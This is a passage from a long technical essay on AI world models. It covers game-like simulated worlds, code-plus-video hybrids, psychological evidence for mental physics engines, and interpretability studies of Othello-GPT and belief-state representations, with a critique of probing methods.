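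Ruthenis's agenda runs into the same problem. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (September 2025) claims that, some practical issues aside, we more or less know how to learn abstractions once we have the set of variables they are defined over. Its subject is how to assemble the data in the first place, which Ruthenis had not yet worked on much.

Inventing predicates also makes a model harder to inspect. P has no name until a person or a language model gives it one. "Locked" would be a good name in this room, but in a larger world the predicates that predict best may not match any word we have.

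## Game-like interactive worlds: the case for and against

A game-like world model is a playable environment with four parts: a persistent state that records what exists, rules that change the state, a set of actions, and a renderer that turns the state into a view. World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) lists much the same parts as the minimum for a world that lasts beyond a single picture. The programs in the previous section had a state, rules and actions, but most had no shapes and drew no pictures.

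A system can be playable without having this form. People can explore the scenes Genie 3 generates, but it has no record of a scene apart from past frames and activations. Someone could save these to a file, but they couldn't look up in that file whether a door is locked.

Supporters of game-like worlds make three claims, which need different evidence:

- A capable system's internal model will come to resemble a game engine, whether or not anyone designed it to.
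- Developers should build world models as game-like environments.
- A playable world is a good way to show people what a system has learned.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A network might store its knowledge in a form that looks nothing like a game and still write good games. Moonlake AI and World Labs, two companies that make tools for generating 3D worlds, argue mainly that developers should build this way. Most of the support for the claim about internal models comes from psychology.

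### The key-and-door room as a game

In a game version of the key-and-door room, the state contains the agent's position and heading, whether it has the key, the door's angle, and a shape for each wall, the door and the key. Positions no longer have to be whole squares. At 60 updates a second, an agent walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 2.5 cm per update. In each update, the engine reads the player's input, works out where everything would move, checks whether any solid shapes would overlap, applies rules such as "the key opens the door", and draws the view.

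The objects' shapes replace some of the rules that the symbolic version needed. The designer doesn't need a rule to keep the agent from walking through a locked door, because the door fills the gap in the wall and the engine stops solid objects from overlapping. Opening the door clears the gap. A ball thrown at the closed door would bounce off it, even if the designer never thought about balls.

As in the symbolic version, an open door stays open however long the agent looks away. A second player who comes in from the other side also sees it open, because both views come from one state. A designer can pause the game, move the key to another corner and start again.

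World Labs argues that a network which predicts the next frame directly from past frames and actions blurs the difference between playing in a world and editing it. Kicking a ball is an action under the world's rules and deleting a wall is a change made from outside, but the network receives both as the same kind of input. Genie 3 has this problem when a user types "the door opens", because an agent playing the game would have to fetch the key, and only someone with access to the editor could skip that step.

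### The case for building worlds this way

Deng, in *Why World Models Need Structure, Not Just Scale*, separates how good a simulated world looks from how well it responds to interaction. A player who turns all the way round should see the same scene again, and a car should not change colour as it drives. Deng, who works at Moonlake, thinks explicit 3D shapes provide this consistency, even if they are quite crude. Current 3D generators can't match video in detail, materials or lighting, but their shapes are already good enough to keep objects in place and run physics on, and a video model can improve the appearance afterwards.

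This is convincing for walls and doors, since a few flat surfaces are enough to keep a door in place, but less so when the consequences depend on fine detail. Whether a real key turns in a lock depends on fractions of a millimetre, and a game avoids the problem with a rule about which key opens which door. Deng gives no measurements of how coarse the shapes can be before the consequences are wrong.

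Fan-yun Sun, a co-founder of Moonlake who appeared with Chris Manning in the Latent Space interview, gives the example of a bowling game. Moonlake's model starts from a prompt and reasons that the ball has to knock down pins, the score has to match the number of fallen pins, and the pins have to reset for the next game. Sun argues that a model that had learned only what bowling looks like would not let anyone practise and find out how to get a high score. Manning suggests testing any world model in a similar way, by checking whether a user can act on the objects in it and see the right consequences, as well as move around and look at the graphics.

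Rules written in code are also easy to change. A programmer can give the key-and-door room the Moon's gravity by changing one number. Sun thinks this is much harder with a model like Genie, which learned from recordings of worlds where gravity hardly varies. One interviewer thinks such models could partly follow an instruction to weaken gravity, but that code allows far more variety. Nobody in the interview cites a test of this, though one would be easy to run.

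Moonlake's third argument is about efficiency. In an essay that Latent Space quotes, Manning, Sun and the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow bet that a disproportionate share of economically valuable tasks don't require high-resolution images. They point out that people with many kinds of sensory limitation can do almost everything. Manning adds that human brains never process most of what reaches the eyes. These are good reasons not to predict every pixel, but they support using a learned vector as much as using a game engine, since both can leave out visual detail.

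World Labs emphasises that a single simulator can serve several purposes because, in its view, both the appearance of a scene and the results of actions in it follow from geometry, physics and dynamics. A model that can simulate a cup should therefore be able to draw it from any angle and predict what happens when someone pushes it. The company's product Marble turns text, images, video or a rough 3D layout into two descriptions of a place. One consists of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged blobs of colour that look like a scene when many are combined. The other is a collision mesh, a surface that a physics engine uses to locate solid objects.

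Because the splats and the mesh describe the scene separately, they may not match. If the splats show an open doorway where the mesh has a solid wall, a robot in the simulation will hit a wall it can't see. Marble also leaves motion to other software, as the Shanghai team pointed out, so it supplies only part of what World Labs says a simulator should provide.

World Labs also argues that people and programs can open a 3D scene and work on it. It compares this with using a language model to sort a million numbers. Asking the model for a sorting program and running it is much more reliable than pasting the list into a prompt and asking for it back in order. Anyone can read the program, test it and run it again with the same result. Similarly, an architect can correct a wall in a generated building without regenerating the rest, and the correction appears in every later view. Different machines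 can also share a scene, so a planning program can mark the area a robot should reach and a safety program can mark areas it must avoid. Two networks, by contrast, can exchange latent vectors only if they use the same latent space.

The comparison between 3D scenes and code is only partly right, because a program specifies what happens, while a scene mostly specifies what is there. A door's shape, for example, doesn't specify that the door needs a key. World Labs addresses this by comparing simulation engines to the chips that run code, but an engine usually supplies only general physics, so someone still has to write the rule about the key. Editable geometry helps people check and correct a layout, but it is much less helpful for checking what a model has learned about cause and effect.

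### The game engine in the head

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people judge physical situations with an "intuitive physics engine" that works like the software in video games. *Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) developed this into the hypothesis of a "game engine in your head". If this hypothesis is right, at least one successful world model, the human one, already works partly like a game engine.

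In the proposed process, a person looks at a scene and reconstructs it as a set of objects with positions, shapes and weights. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* calls this step "derendering" because it reverses rendering. The person then runs the scene forward in small steps to see what happens. Since they are unsure of the exact positions and weights, they do this several times with slightly different values, and their answer reflects how often each result occurs.

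Battaglia and colleagues showed people towers of blocks and asked them to judge whether each would fall and in which direction. In another experiment, people saw red and green blocks on a table and judged which colour would lose more blocks if something struck the table at a given point. The researchers compared people's average judgments with the predictions of a physics engine. Ullman and colleagues report that the judgments about stability matched an engine that included uncertainty about the blocks, but did not match one given their exact positions.

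Suppose a 10 cm block rests on another and sticks out by 4.5 cm. The exact engine correctly predicts that it will stay up, because it falls only if more than half of it hangs over the edge. But if a person's estimate of the overhang has a typical error of 1 cm (one standard deviation), the block will fall in 31% of their simulations. If it sticks out by 5.5 cm, the exact engine correctly predicts that it will fall, and it falls in 69% of the person's simulations. The exact engine therefore gives opposite answers for two towers that look nearly the same, while the uncertain one gives intermediate probabilities for both, which is closer to how people hesitate over such towers.

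Battaglia and colleagues found that a single model of this kind fitted data from five different tasks. Some evidence from infants is more specific to game engines. To save time, these engines often detect collisions with a simple box drawn around an object instead of its real shape. Such an engine will wrongly predict that an L-shaped object stays on a ledge that supports only part of it. Infants younger than about 12 and a half months seem to expect the same thing. Ullman and colleagues think that game engines and brains may have arrived at similar shortcuts because both must make good enough predictions quickly with little computing power.

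Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, accept that people sometimes run something like a simulation but think it plays at most a small part in physical reasoning. Much of their case rests on errors that vary with the task. People did extremely badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cut the string, and many of the drawings had the wrong general shape, but they were much more accurate when asked to place a bucket to catch the same weight. An internal physics engine that computed the path should have helped with both tasks.

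People can also answer some questions without simulating anything. In one experiment, people had to say which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. When the obstacles left only one possible answer, people found it much earlier than the simulation model predicted.

An older experiment gives some support to both sides. People had to say which of two glasses must tilt further before it pours. The glasses were equally tall and filled to the same level, but one was narrow and the other wide. The narrow one must tilt further. If both glasses are 12 cm tall and filled to 9 cm, a glass 6 cm wide pours at 45 degrees and one 12 cm wide at about 27 degrees. Of the 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong, while people who imagined tilting them did much better. So mental simulation can give people knowledge they otherwise lack, but they don't always use it when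 it would help.

Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that a mental engine makes errors because it takes shortcuts. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) notes that simplified simulations can make the same pattern of mistakes as people. For example, a person might simulate only the objects that seem relevant and so miss a collision with another one. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test if researchers can choose different shortcuts for each task. The paper also accepts that a set of general rules might do as well as a simulation.

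A model that matches people's answers doesn't prove that the brain produces them the same way. *Life and Understanding* (2016) makes this point about the tower experiments, whose model runs on an ordinary physics software library. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025), the debate is still open, and some recent experiments suggest that people use fast but inflexible habits instead of a simulation. Ullman and colleagues themselves say that people are bad at simulating spinning objects, and that a simulator doesn't explain how people come up with the right hypothesis.

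The psychological evidence therefore supports only the claim that approximate simulation of separate objects is a workable way to predict everyday physics a second or two ahead. It is weak evidence about whether a network trained on video or text will develop the same structure, because a brain has a different history and different constraints.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness of a game is that it contains only what someone put in it. This limits ordinary objects as well as the crowds in the stadium argument for video models. Davis and colleagues note that a typical household has about a dozen kinds of cutting tool, including knives, scissors, a grater and a saw, and that most people know what would happen if they used the wrong one. A knife in a game usually does only the few things its designers planned. To predict what a grater does to a candle, the engine would need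 a model of how both materials break.

Part of the reply is that components can combine in ways their designers didn't plan. Sun says that sound in Moonlake's worlds comes from the right direction partly because the simulation code already tracks positions. A language model can also write new rules when a player tries something unexpected, which helps if the system detects that a rule is missing. A candle that stays whole under the grater produces no error message, so the system may not detect the missing rule.

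Hawke's argument that explicit representations hinder end-to-end learning also applies to games. End-to-end training depends on calculating how a small change in each part of a system would affect the final error. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but small changes are often impossible in a game's explicit parts, because a lock is either open or closed and a mesh has a whole number of triangles. Hawke adds that 3D generators do not model how the world evolves. This is a fair criticism of Marble's output but less so of a Moonlake game, which has rules for what happens next.

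Hawke's objection seems right for learning from raw video at scale. Language models already learn programs without end-to-end training, by running the code and correcting its failures. But those programs described small worlds from tidy records, and nobody has shown that the method can learn from a million hours of video, as V-JEPA 2 did. There is also no equally large supply of 3D data to use instead. World Labs says that 3D data with materials and physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video.

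World Labs also warns that generated geometry can look right and still break the physics, for example when surfaces pass through each other or objects are the wrong size. Suppose a generator makes the key-and-door room ten times too large. A still picture would look the same, but the key would fall from a table 8 metres high instead of 80 cm, and would take 1.3 seconds to land instead of 0.4. A robot trained in this room would learn the wrong timing for falling objects.

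Explicit geometry lets software measure the table and check for overlapping surfaces before anyone uses the room. A similar error would be much harder to find in a video model. But correct shapes don't guarantee correct physics. Davis and colleagues cite comparisons of leading physics engines in which each engine was unreliable in some areas and none was best at everything. Engineers who test robots in simulation see the same problem when the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one.

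Other parts of the world have no natural representation as a 3D scene. When two companies sign a contract, they change what each of them may do, with almost no physical change. A fall in a share price or an insult has no useful 3D form either. World Labs describes geometry, physics and dynamics as "the world itself", which leaves out most of economics, law and social life.

A supporter could answer that games don't have to be spatial. A trading game can have prices as its state, rules for trading, buying and selling as its actions, and a table of figures as its renderer. Sun says Moonlake's model should choose whatever representation suits the task and need not always use a physics engine. But without shapes and physics, a game-like model is a symbolic model with a display, and the arguments about coarse 3D no longer apply to it.

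### Walking through what a model knows

A playable display may also fail to match the internal structures a system uses to compute. For example, a language model might write a game about a kitchen but answer questions about cooking using structures quite different from those in the game.

In *Places of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user called ank proposes "place AI", which would turn language models into 3D places that people can explore. Ank compares a chatbot to a librarian who reads out short quotations and lets nobody into the library. In a place AI, people would walk among the model's contents and make all the choices themselves. Ank argues that this would be safe because the model would be a static object, like a statue.

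In one of the post's examples, a player starts next to a monkey, representing the prompt "monkey". The nearest object is a pair of chewing lips, and walking to it changes the prompt to "monkey chews". A banana is now close by, an apple is a bit further, and an old tyre is on the horizon because monkeys rarely chew tyres.

The distances in such a place would have to match the probabilities that the model gives to each next word, which depend on all the text so far. If the prompt began "At the tyre factory", the tyre should be closer, so one fixed arrangement can't be right for every prompt. Making a separate arrangement for each prompt is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten words. A program would have to run the model at each step and build the surroundings as the player moved, so the place would no longer be a finished object like a statue.

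A three-dimensional display would also have to distort some of the relationships between words. In three dimensions, at most four points can all be the same distance from one another, but a language model's vectors have thousands of dimensions, so thousands of words can be equally far apart.

Even an accurate map of next words would show what the model outputs, not how it produces that output. To show the inner workings, each object in the playable world would have to correspond to something inside the network. Researchers could test this by changing that part of the network and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the playable world. The post reports no such test. Readers who replied to ank were sceptical, and one wrote that wrapping "fake grass" around a library of texts was not the solution. A playable world could still be a good way to explore a model's suggestions,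 as long as nobody mistakes it for a view of the model's reasoning.

### Code underneath, video on top

Several developers now combine explicit state with a video model. The state determines what happens, and the video model determines how it looks.

Moonlake uses two models for this. A reasoning model builds the world with code, a physics engine and other tools, and handles persistence and cause and effect. A diffusion model then redraws the engine's plain graphics in a realistic style or any other. Sun expects this to replace conventional rendering. He also wants the redrawing to become part of the game, so that, for example, a player's bullets turn into apples after they collect ten apples.

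It is difficult to identify surfaces for the video model without also leading it to copy the plain graphics. If it receives a fully coloured 3D scene, the poor materials and lighting tend to carry over into the result, but with only the distance to each surface, it may draw the same wall in brick one moment and plaster the next. Deng describes a compromise in which each patch of a surface carries a code that distinguishes it from other patches but doesn't specify a colour or style. When the player turns back to the door, the same codes come back into view, which makes the video model more likely to draw the same door. The model presumably still needs some memory of what it drew before, since the codes don't record it. Deng gives no results for this method.

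Moonlake has not decided how much to leave to the video model. Sun says the company has built several versions that divide the work between code and the video model slightly differently, and that customers sometimes want the video model to handle something code had been doing.

Yiwen Chen, Guosheng Lin and Chi Zhang give a much fuller account of a similar system in *Code World Model*, published in August 2026. Their main example is a fantasy game in which a player assassinates the ruler of a city and leaves. The killing should affect the succession, trade, rival factions and the behaviour of many characters, and the player may not see the results until much later. A video model that remembers less than a minute can't keep track of all that. A language model could reason about it, but would be too slow to update thousands of details many times a second. The researchers therefore divide the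 work:

1. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, reads the state of the world and decides what an event should lead to. It then changes the state or writes new rules, for example for extra patrols after the assassination.
2. Ordinary code applies the rules many times a second. It updates positions, collisions and damage without calling the agent.
3. A simple program draws a rough version of the current view, which the researchers call a proxy. It shows where things are and how they and the camera move, but leaves out materials and lighting.
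4. A video model turns the proxy and a written description into detailed video.

If e is the state that the code keeps, v is the visual state and a is an action, the two updates are

e′ = T(e, a)

v′ ~ G(v, e′)

Here T stands for the agent and its code, and G for the video model. The new picture depends on the previous picture and the new state.

Chen and colleagues considered two simpler designs. In their tests, describing everything to the video model in words gave too little control over the exact movements of people and the camera. A complete 3D world would give that control, but every new creature or object would need its own model, animations and physics. The proxy is a compromise between the two. Its level of detail is also a compromise, because more detail gives the researchers better control of the picture, but the agent has to produce that detail, and current agents can't reliably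 control every joint of a moving body.

The researchers made the video model by adapting MiniMax-H3, an existing model. They trained it on 9,420 overlapping five-second clips, cut from about 5.6 hours of the game Grand Theft Auto V recorded with matching proxies. Each proxy frame has one-sixteenth as many pixels as the finished frame, so it adds little computation. The coding agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

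The adapted model followed the proxies closely in scenes that look nothing like Grand Theft Auto, including an ink painting with a flying boat and a cartoon character dancing in the courtyard of a wizard academy. This suggests that a few hours of paired recordings can train a video model to follow a rough proxy without losing its ability to generate other styles. But the evidence consists of sample videos and side-by-side comparisons, with no measurements of how often the model departs from the proxy.

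The prototype also falls far short of the fantasy game. The agent started from game code that already handled controls and collisions, and used scenes from big-budget games as templates. The system doesn't run in real time either. A person plays in the rough proxy world, and the video model later produces the finished version from a recording. Chen and colleagues say that current coding agents still struggle to build very complex game mechanisms from scratch, and they don't test whether an agent could manage the aftermath of an assassination.

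Keeping appearances consistent is also only partly solved. The prototype makes long videos in overlapping pieces, each adding 3.75 seconds. For each new piece, the video model receives the last 1.4 seconds of the previous one and a reference image of the opening scene. In the key-and-door room, the code would keep a record indefinitely that the door is open. But if the video model added a scratch to the door that was not in the reference image, the scratch could disappear after the agent looked away for a few seconds. The full design would store such details in the state and supply them again when needed.

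Hybrids partly answer the complaint that games contain only what someone coded, because the video model can add cloth that moves in the wind or a flag that nobody planned. In the two equations, though, the picture never changes the code's state. If the video model draws the agent knocking over a vase that isn't in that state, the broken pieces can't trip anyone later. The researchers intend the agent to use the generated video as feedback, so the agent could in principle notice the vase and add it to the state, but they haven't demonstrated this.

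The system deals better with things that have no shape, such as succession and trade. Because that part of the world model is symbolic, they can stay in the code as ordinary variables and rules, and only their visible effects have to appear in the proxy.

Hawke's objection about end-to-end learning still applies, because errors in the finished video aren't used to correct the rules. Simple proxy shapes leave less room for broken geometry, but Chen and colleagues rely on the video model for small-scale motion and contact between objects, so the video can still get the physics of these wrong.

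A realistic picture can also make it harder to see what the system is computing with. The video model might draw the door slightly open when the state records it as locked, and a viewer would have no reason to doubt the picture. The hybrid at least lets a person check this by comparing the finished frame with the proxy and looking up the lock's value in the code.

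## World models that training produces without a chosen form

Designers of video-like, latent-state, symbolic and game-like models choose the kind of state in advance. The remaining view is that nobody has to choose, because training will produce whatever structure the task rewards. Researchers then have to find out what that structure is.

It isn't obvious that such a network needs an internal model. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) try to prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have an internal model.

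### What an agent's choices give away

The theorem is about an agent that picks actions based on a goal and what has happened so far. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the door and then opening it, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

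The proof recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the lock in the key-and-door room is stiff, so that using the key opens the door with some probability p, and the door locks itself again afterwards. A researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left, then try the lock ten times and open the door at most r times, or it can turn right, then try ten times and open the door more than r times. The agent has no control over the lock, so it should pick the more likely alternative, and its first turn shows which one it picked.

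If p is 0.7, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65 and more than seven times with probability 0.38. A perfect agent therefore turns right when r is 6 and left when r is 7. The researcher estimates from this switch at 7 out of 10 that p is about 0.7. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model. A less competent agent might choose wrongly when the alternatives are close, so with δ at 0.5, the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

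In general, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 gives an estimate within 0.07 of the truth. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best agent, needs a depth of 901 for the same guarantee. So even an unreliable agent must have accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.01, the first agent's estimate could be off by 0.015, which is more than p itself, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

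Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

No real agent is competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents that each failed completely at some goals, in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. It also reports a version for environments the agent can't fully see, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open and that matters more in practice.

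The theorem doesn't determine how the agent encodes this information. The researcher only poses goals and records first moves, so two agents that make the same choices yield the same transition model, even if one consults an enormous table and the other runs a physics engine. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. I think the agent "contains" a world model only in roughly the way that a table of distances between towns contains a map, so the theorem can't be evidence for one form over another. Researchers have to look inside the network to find the form.

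### A board inside a game-playing network

The best-known attempt to find such a world model is Othello-GPT, described in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on game transcripts, which list only the squares played. There are far too many possible games for the model to memorise.

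*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that OthelloGPT was never given the rules or shown a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe for one square is trained to predict from the network's activations partway through a game whether that square is empty, black or white. The network's own weights stay fixed. Probes with a hidden layer predicted the board well, but linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, did not.

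The researchers then changed the network's activations, but not the list of moves, so that the probe read a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the network used its internal board to predict moves.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work after all if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Suppose the network stores two numbers. One is +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The other is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Black discs are then at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). No straight line separates the black points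 from the white ones, so a linear probe can't recover the colour, but a probe with a hidden layer can do so by multiplying the two numbers.

"Mine" and "yours" are also the more useful categories for the network, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so the network needs to learn it only once. The researchers had looked for the wrong facts, which is a risk whenever people choose the vocabulary for a probe or a symbolic model.

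Later work found similar representations in other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes linear board representations in transformers with as few as one layer and one attention head, and reports that they get stronger with depth. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier experiments. The similarity makes it unlikely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that the networks update the board in similar ways.

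A representation of the board also captures only a state and doesn't predict what comes next. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a definition of "world model" based on probing, and acknowledges that its criteria are relatively weak and leave out actions and their results. Richens and colleagues require a world model to be predictive, so people who say that a network "has a world model" may mean quite different things.

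### One board, many local rules

In 2024 a LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network applies many local rules to the board rather than one general procedure. Each rule covers a particular pattern on particular squares. For example, one neuron might respond when a player has just moved to a certain corner and the next two squares are occupied, and help mark those two discs as flipped. Another neuron would handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

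This is compatible with the finding that the network represents the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. A large collection of local rules can carry out each step while the board remains a single shared representation.

Such a collection of rules could identify every legal move without representing the general idea of trapping a line. A trapped line runs in one of eight directions and contains one to six discs. On an 8 by 8 board, excluding the four central squares that are occupied from the start, this gives 960 combinations of square, direction and length. A network with 25 million parameters has ample capacity for one rule per combination.

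A complete set of local rules would be a good model of which moves are legal, but training may leave gaps, particularly for long lines, which are rare. A network that learned a general rule from short lines would also get long ones right. One with local rules would have to learn each long line separately, and missing a few would barely change its average accuracy. The choice of training games therefore matters a lot. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that the Othello network trained on synthetic games handled forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

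The same distinction applies to the key-and-door room. A network might have one rule that using the key opens the door, or a separate rule for each position from which this happened in training. Either kind of network could pass the same probe for "the door is open", but their predictions would differ if someone moved the door.

### Belief states laid out in a triangle

An Othello network can work out the exact board from the moves. When the observations leave the state uncertain, good prediction depends on the belief state instead, as in the formula for video prediction. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would learn to represent belief states.

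Their data came from hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each move. One example produces a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, over and over. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these three comes next. An observer sees only the digits and updates its belief about the hidden state after each one, as in the four-square example but without any actions.

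An observer who starts with no idea where the process is and sees "01" knows that a random digit comes next. One who sees "10" should consider the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. Both observers give the next digit even odds of being 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three-in-four chance of being 1 in the second. Belief states therefore contain more information than the odds for the next symbol.

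For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on the symbols, recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for every possible input, and used linear regression to map these numbers to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal.

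A regression on 64 numbers might produce an impressive picture by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each input was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

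A second process produces two random digits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The transformer kept these states apart, even though it can reread the whole sequence at every step and so has no obvious need to. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched differences in next-digit odds much less well (R² = 0.31). The pattern was missing from the final layer, which only has to produce the next digit, but appeared when the researchers combined all the layers.

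These experiments are the clearest case of researchers using theory to predict the form of an internal model before anyone looked for it. But the processes are tiny, and the researchers knew the hidden states and could calculate the correct beliefs. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. The regression shows how the information is arranged but doesn't show that the network relies on that arrangement.

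*AI in a vat* (2025) extends the same mathematics to systems that take actions. It also gives a reason to doubt that training will always produce readable beliefs. Some world models can be made smaller than a list of probabilities allows, but the smaller versions may contain negative "probabilities", which have no ordinary interpretation. If training favours small models, a network might learn one of these, and a researcher looking for beliefs could miss it.

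### How probes and interventions can mislead

A probe with enough capacity can compute the answer itself. Given only the raw list of Othello moves, a large probe could learn the rules and calculate the board, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. This makes results on video models hard to interpret. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), linear probes on the V-JEPA family scored 43–48% on one physics test that uses pairs of videos. Probes with a hidden layer scored 72–88%, and probes that could compare different moments scored above 93%. The information was in the network in some sense, but we can't tell how much the better probes computed themselves.

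Using only linear probes reduces this problem, but they can miss information that is present, as they did with black and white discs. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, constructed an example by reversibly scrambling the exact state of a simulated cart and pole. Linear probes did badly on the scrambled state, although it had lost no information.

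Probing works better when researchers vary the probe and also run it on controls where it should fail. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) did this for DIAMOND and IRIS, two models of the Atari game Breakout. IRIS turns each frame into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. As controls, Zhang also trained the same probes on a random network, on shuffled labels and on raw pixels. A score of 0 means a probe did no better than guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position, a linear probe scored 0.85 on IRIS and below zero on all three controls. For the paddle's position, it scored 0.9994 on IRIS but also 0.9989 on raw pixels, so the paddle result is almost no evidence of what IRIS learned. Most of the ball result comes from the part of IRIS that compresses single frames, which scored 0.83 before the transformer was applied.

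A probe can also find information that the network never uses. A network that opens doors might record the colour of the walls because colour was in the input, and a probe would read it perfectly. Researchers usually check for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Zhang shifted the activations in IRIS along the direction that a probe had found for the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

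I don't think this follows. A larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang doesn't report trying pushes of the same size in random directions. Zhang also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether IRIS predicted the ball further to the left when the edit moved it left. The Othello experiment is more convincing because the new moves had to fit the new board.

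Large edits cause a separate problem, since they can push activations to values that no real input produces. The network's response may then reflect its behaviour when broken. Researchers can guard against this by keeping edits within the normal range, or by using activation patching, which copies an activation from a real run. For example, they could take the activations from an episode where the agent has the key and copy one part into an otherwise identical episode where it doesn't. If m is some measure of the output, such as the predicted chance that the door opens, the usual score is

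(m_patched − m_without) / (m_with − m_without)

The score ranges from 0, when the copied part accounts for none of the difference, to 1, when it accounts for all of it. But copying one part can produce a combination of parts that never occurs naturally.

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection to interventions. They say that expecting an agent's behaviour to stay consistent when someone edits its model comes close to assuming that it already has a causal world model, so using this consistency as proof risks circularity. The objection seems too strong for Othello-GPT, because the edits could have produced random moves and didn't. But it is a fair warning about failed edits, since a network may have a world model and still respond badly to an edit.

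Finally, a probe for the state can miss errors in the dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to the predicted transitions. Probes still read the state perfectly while the planner's reward fell. They propose a stricter test, which compares two routes to the next latent state:

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

The model encodes the current state with r and predicts the result of action a with its learned dynamics f̂. For every state and action, this prediction should match the encoding of the state that the real environment f reaches after the same action. Different states should also have different encodings. None of the three latent world models tested, which included DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel, met this standard, partly because they estimated velocity badly from images.

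### Looking inside video and latent models

These methods can also test the claim from the previous section that a capable system's internal model will come to resemble a game engine. A game engine stores an object's velocity as a few numbers and uses them for everything that depends on motion. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar representation in V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels.

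Researchers trained probes on every layer of video models such as V-JEPA 2 to tell possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from near chance to about 85–95% around a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. With videos of a single rolling ball, the researchers could read its speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. They could read acceleration as early as velocity, whereas a physics engine that calculated acceleration from velocity would need the velocity first.

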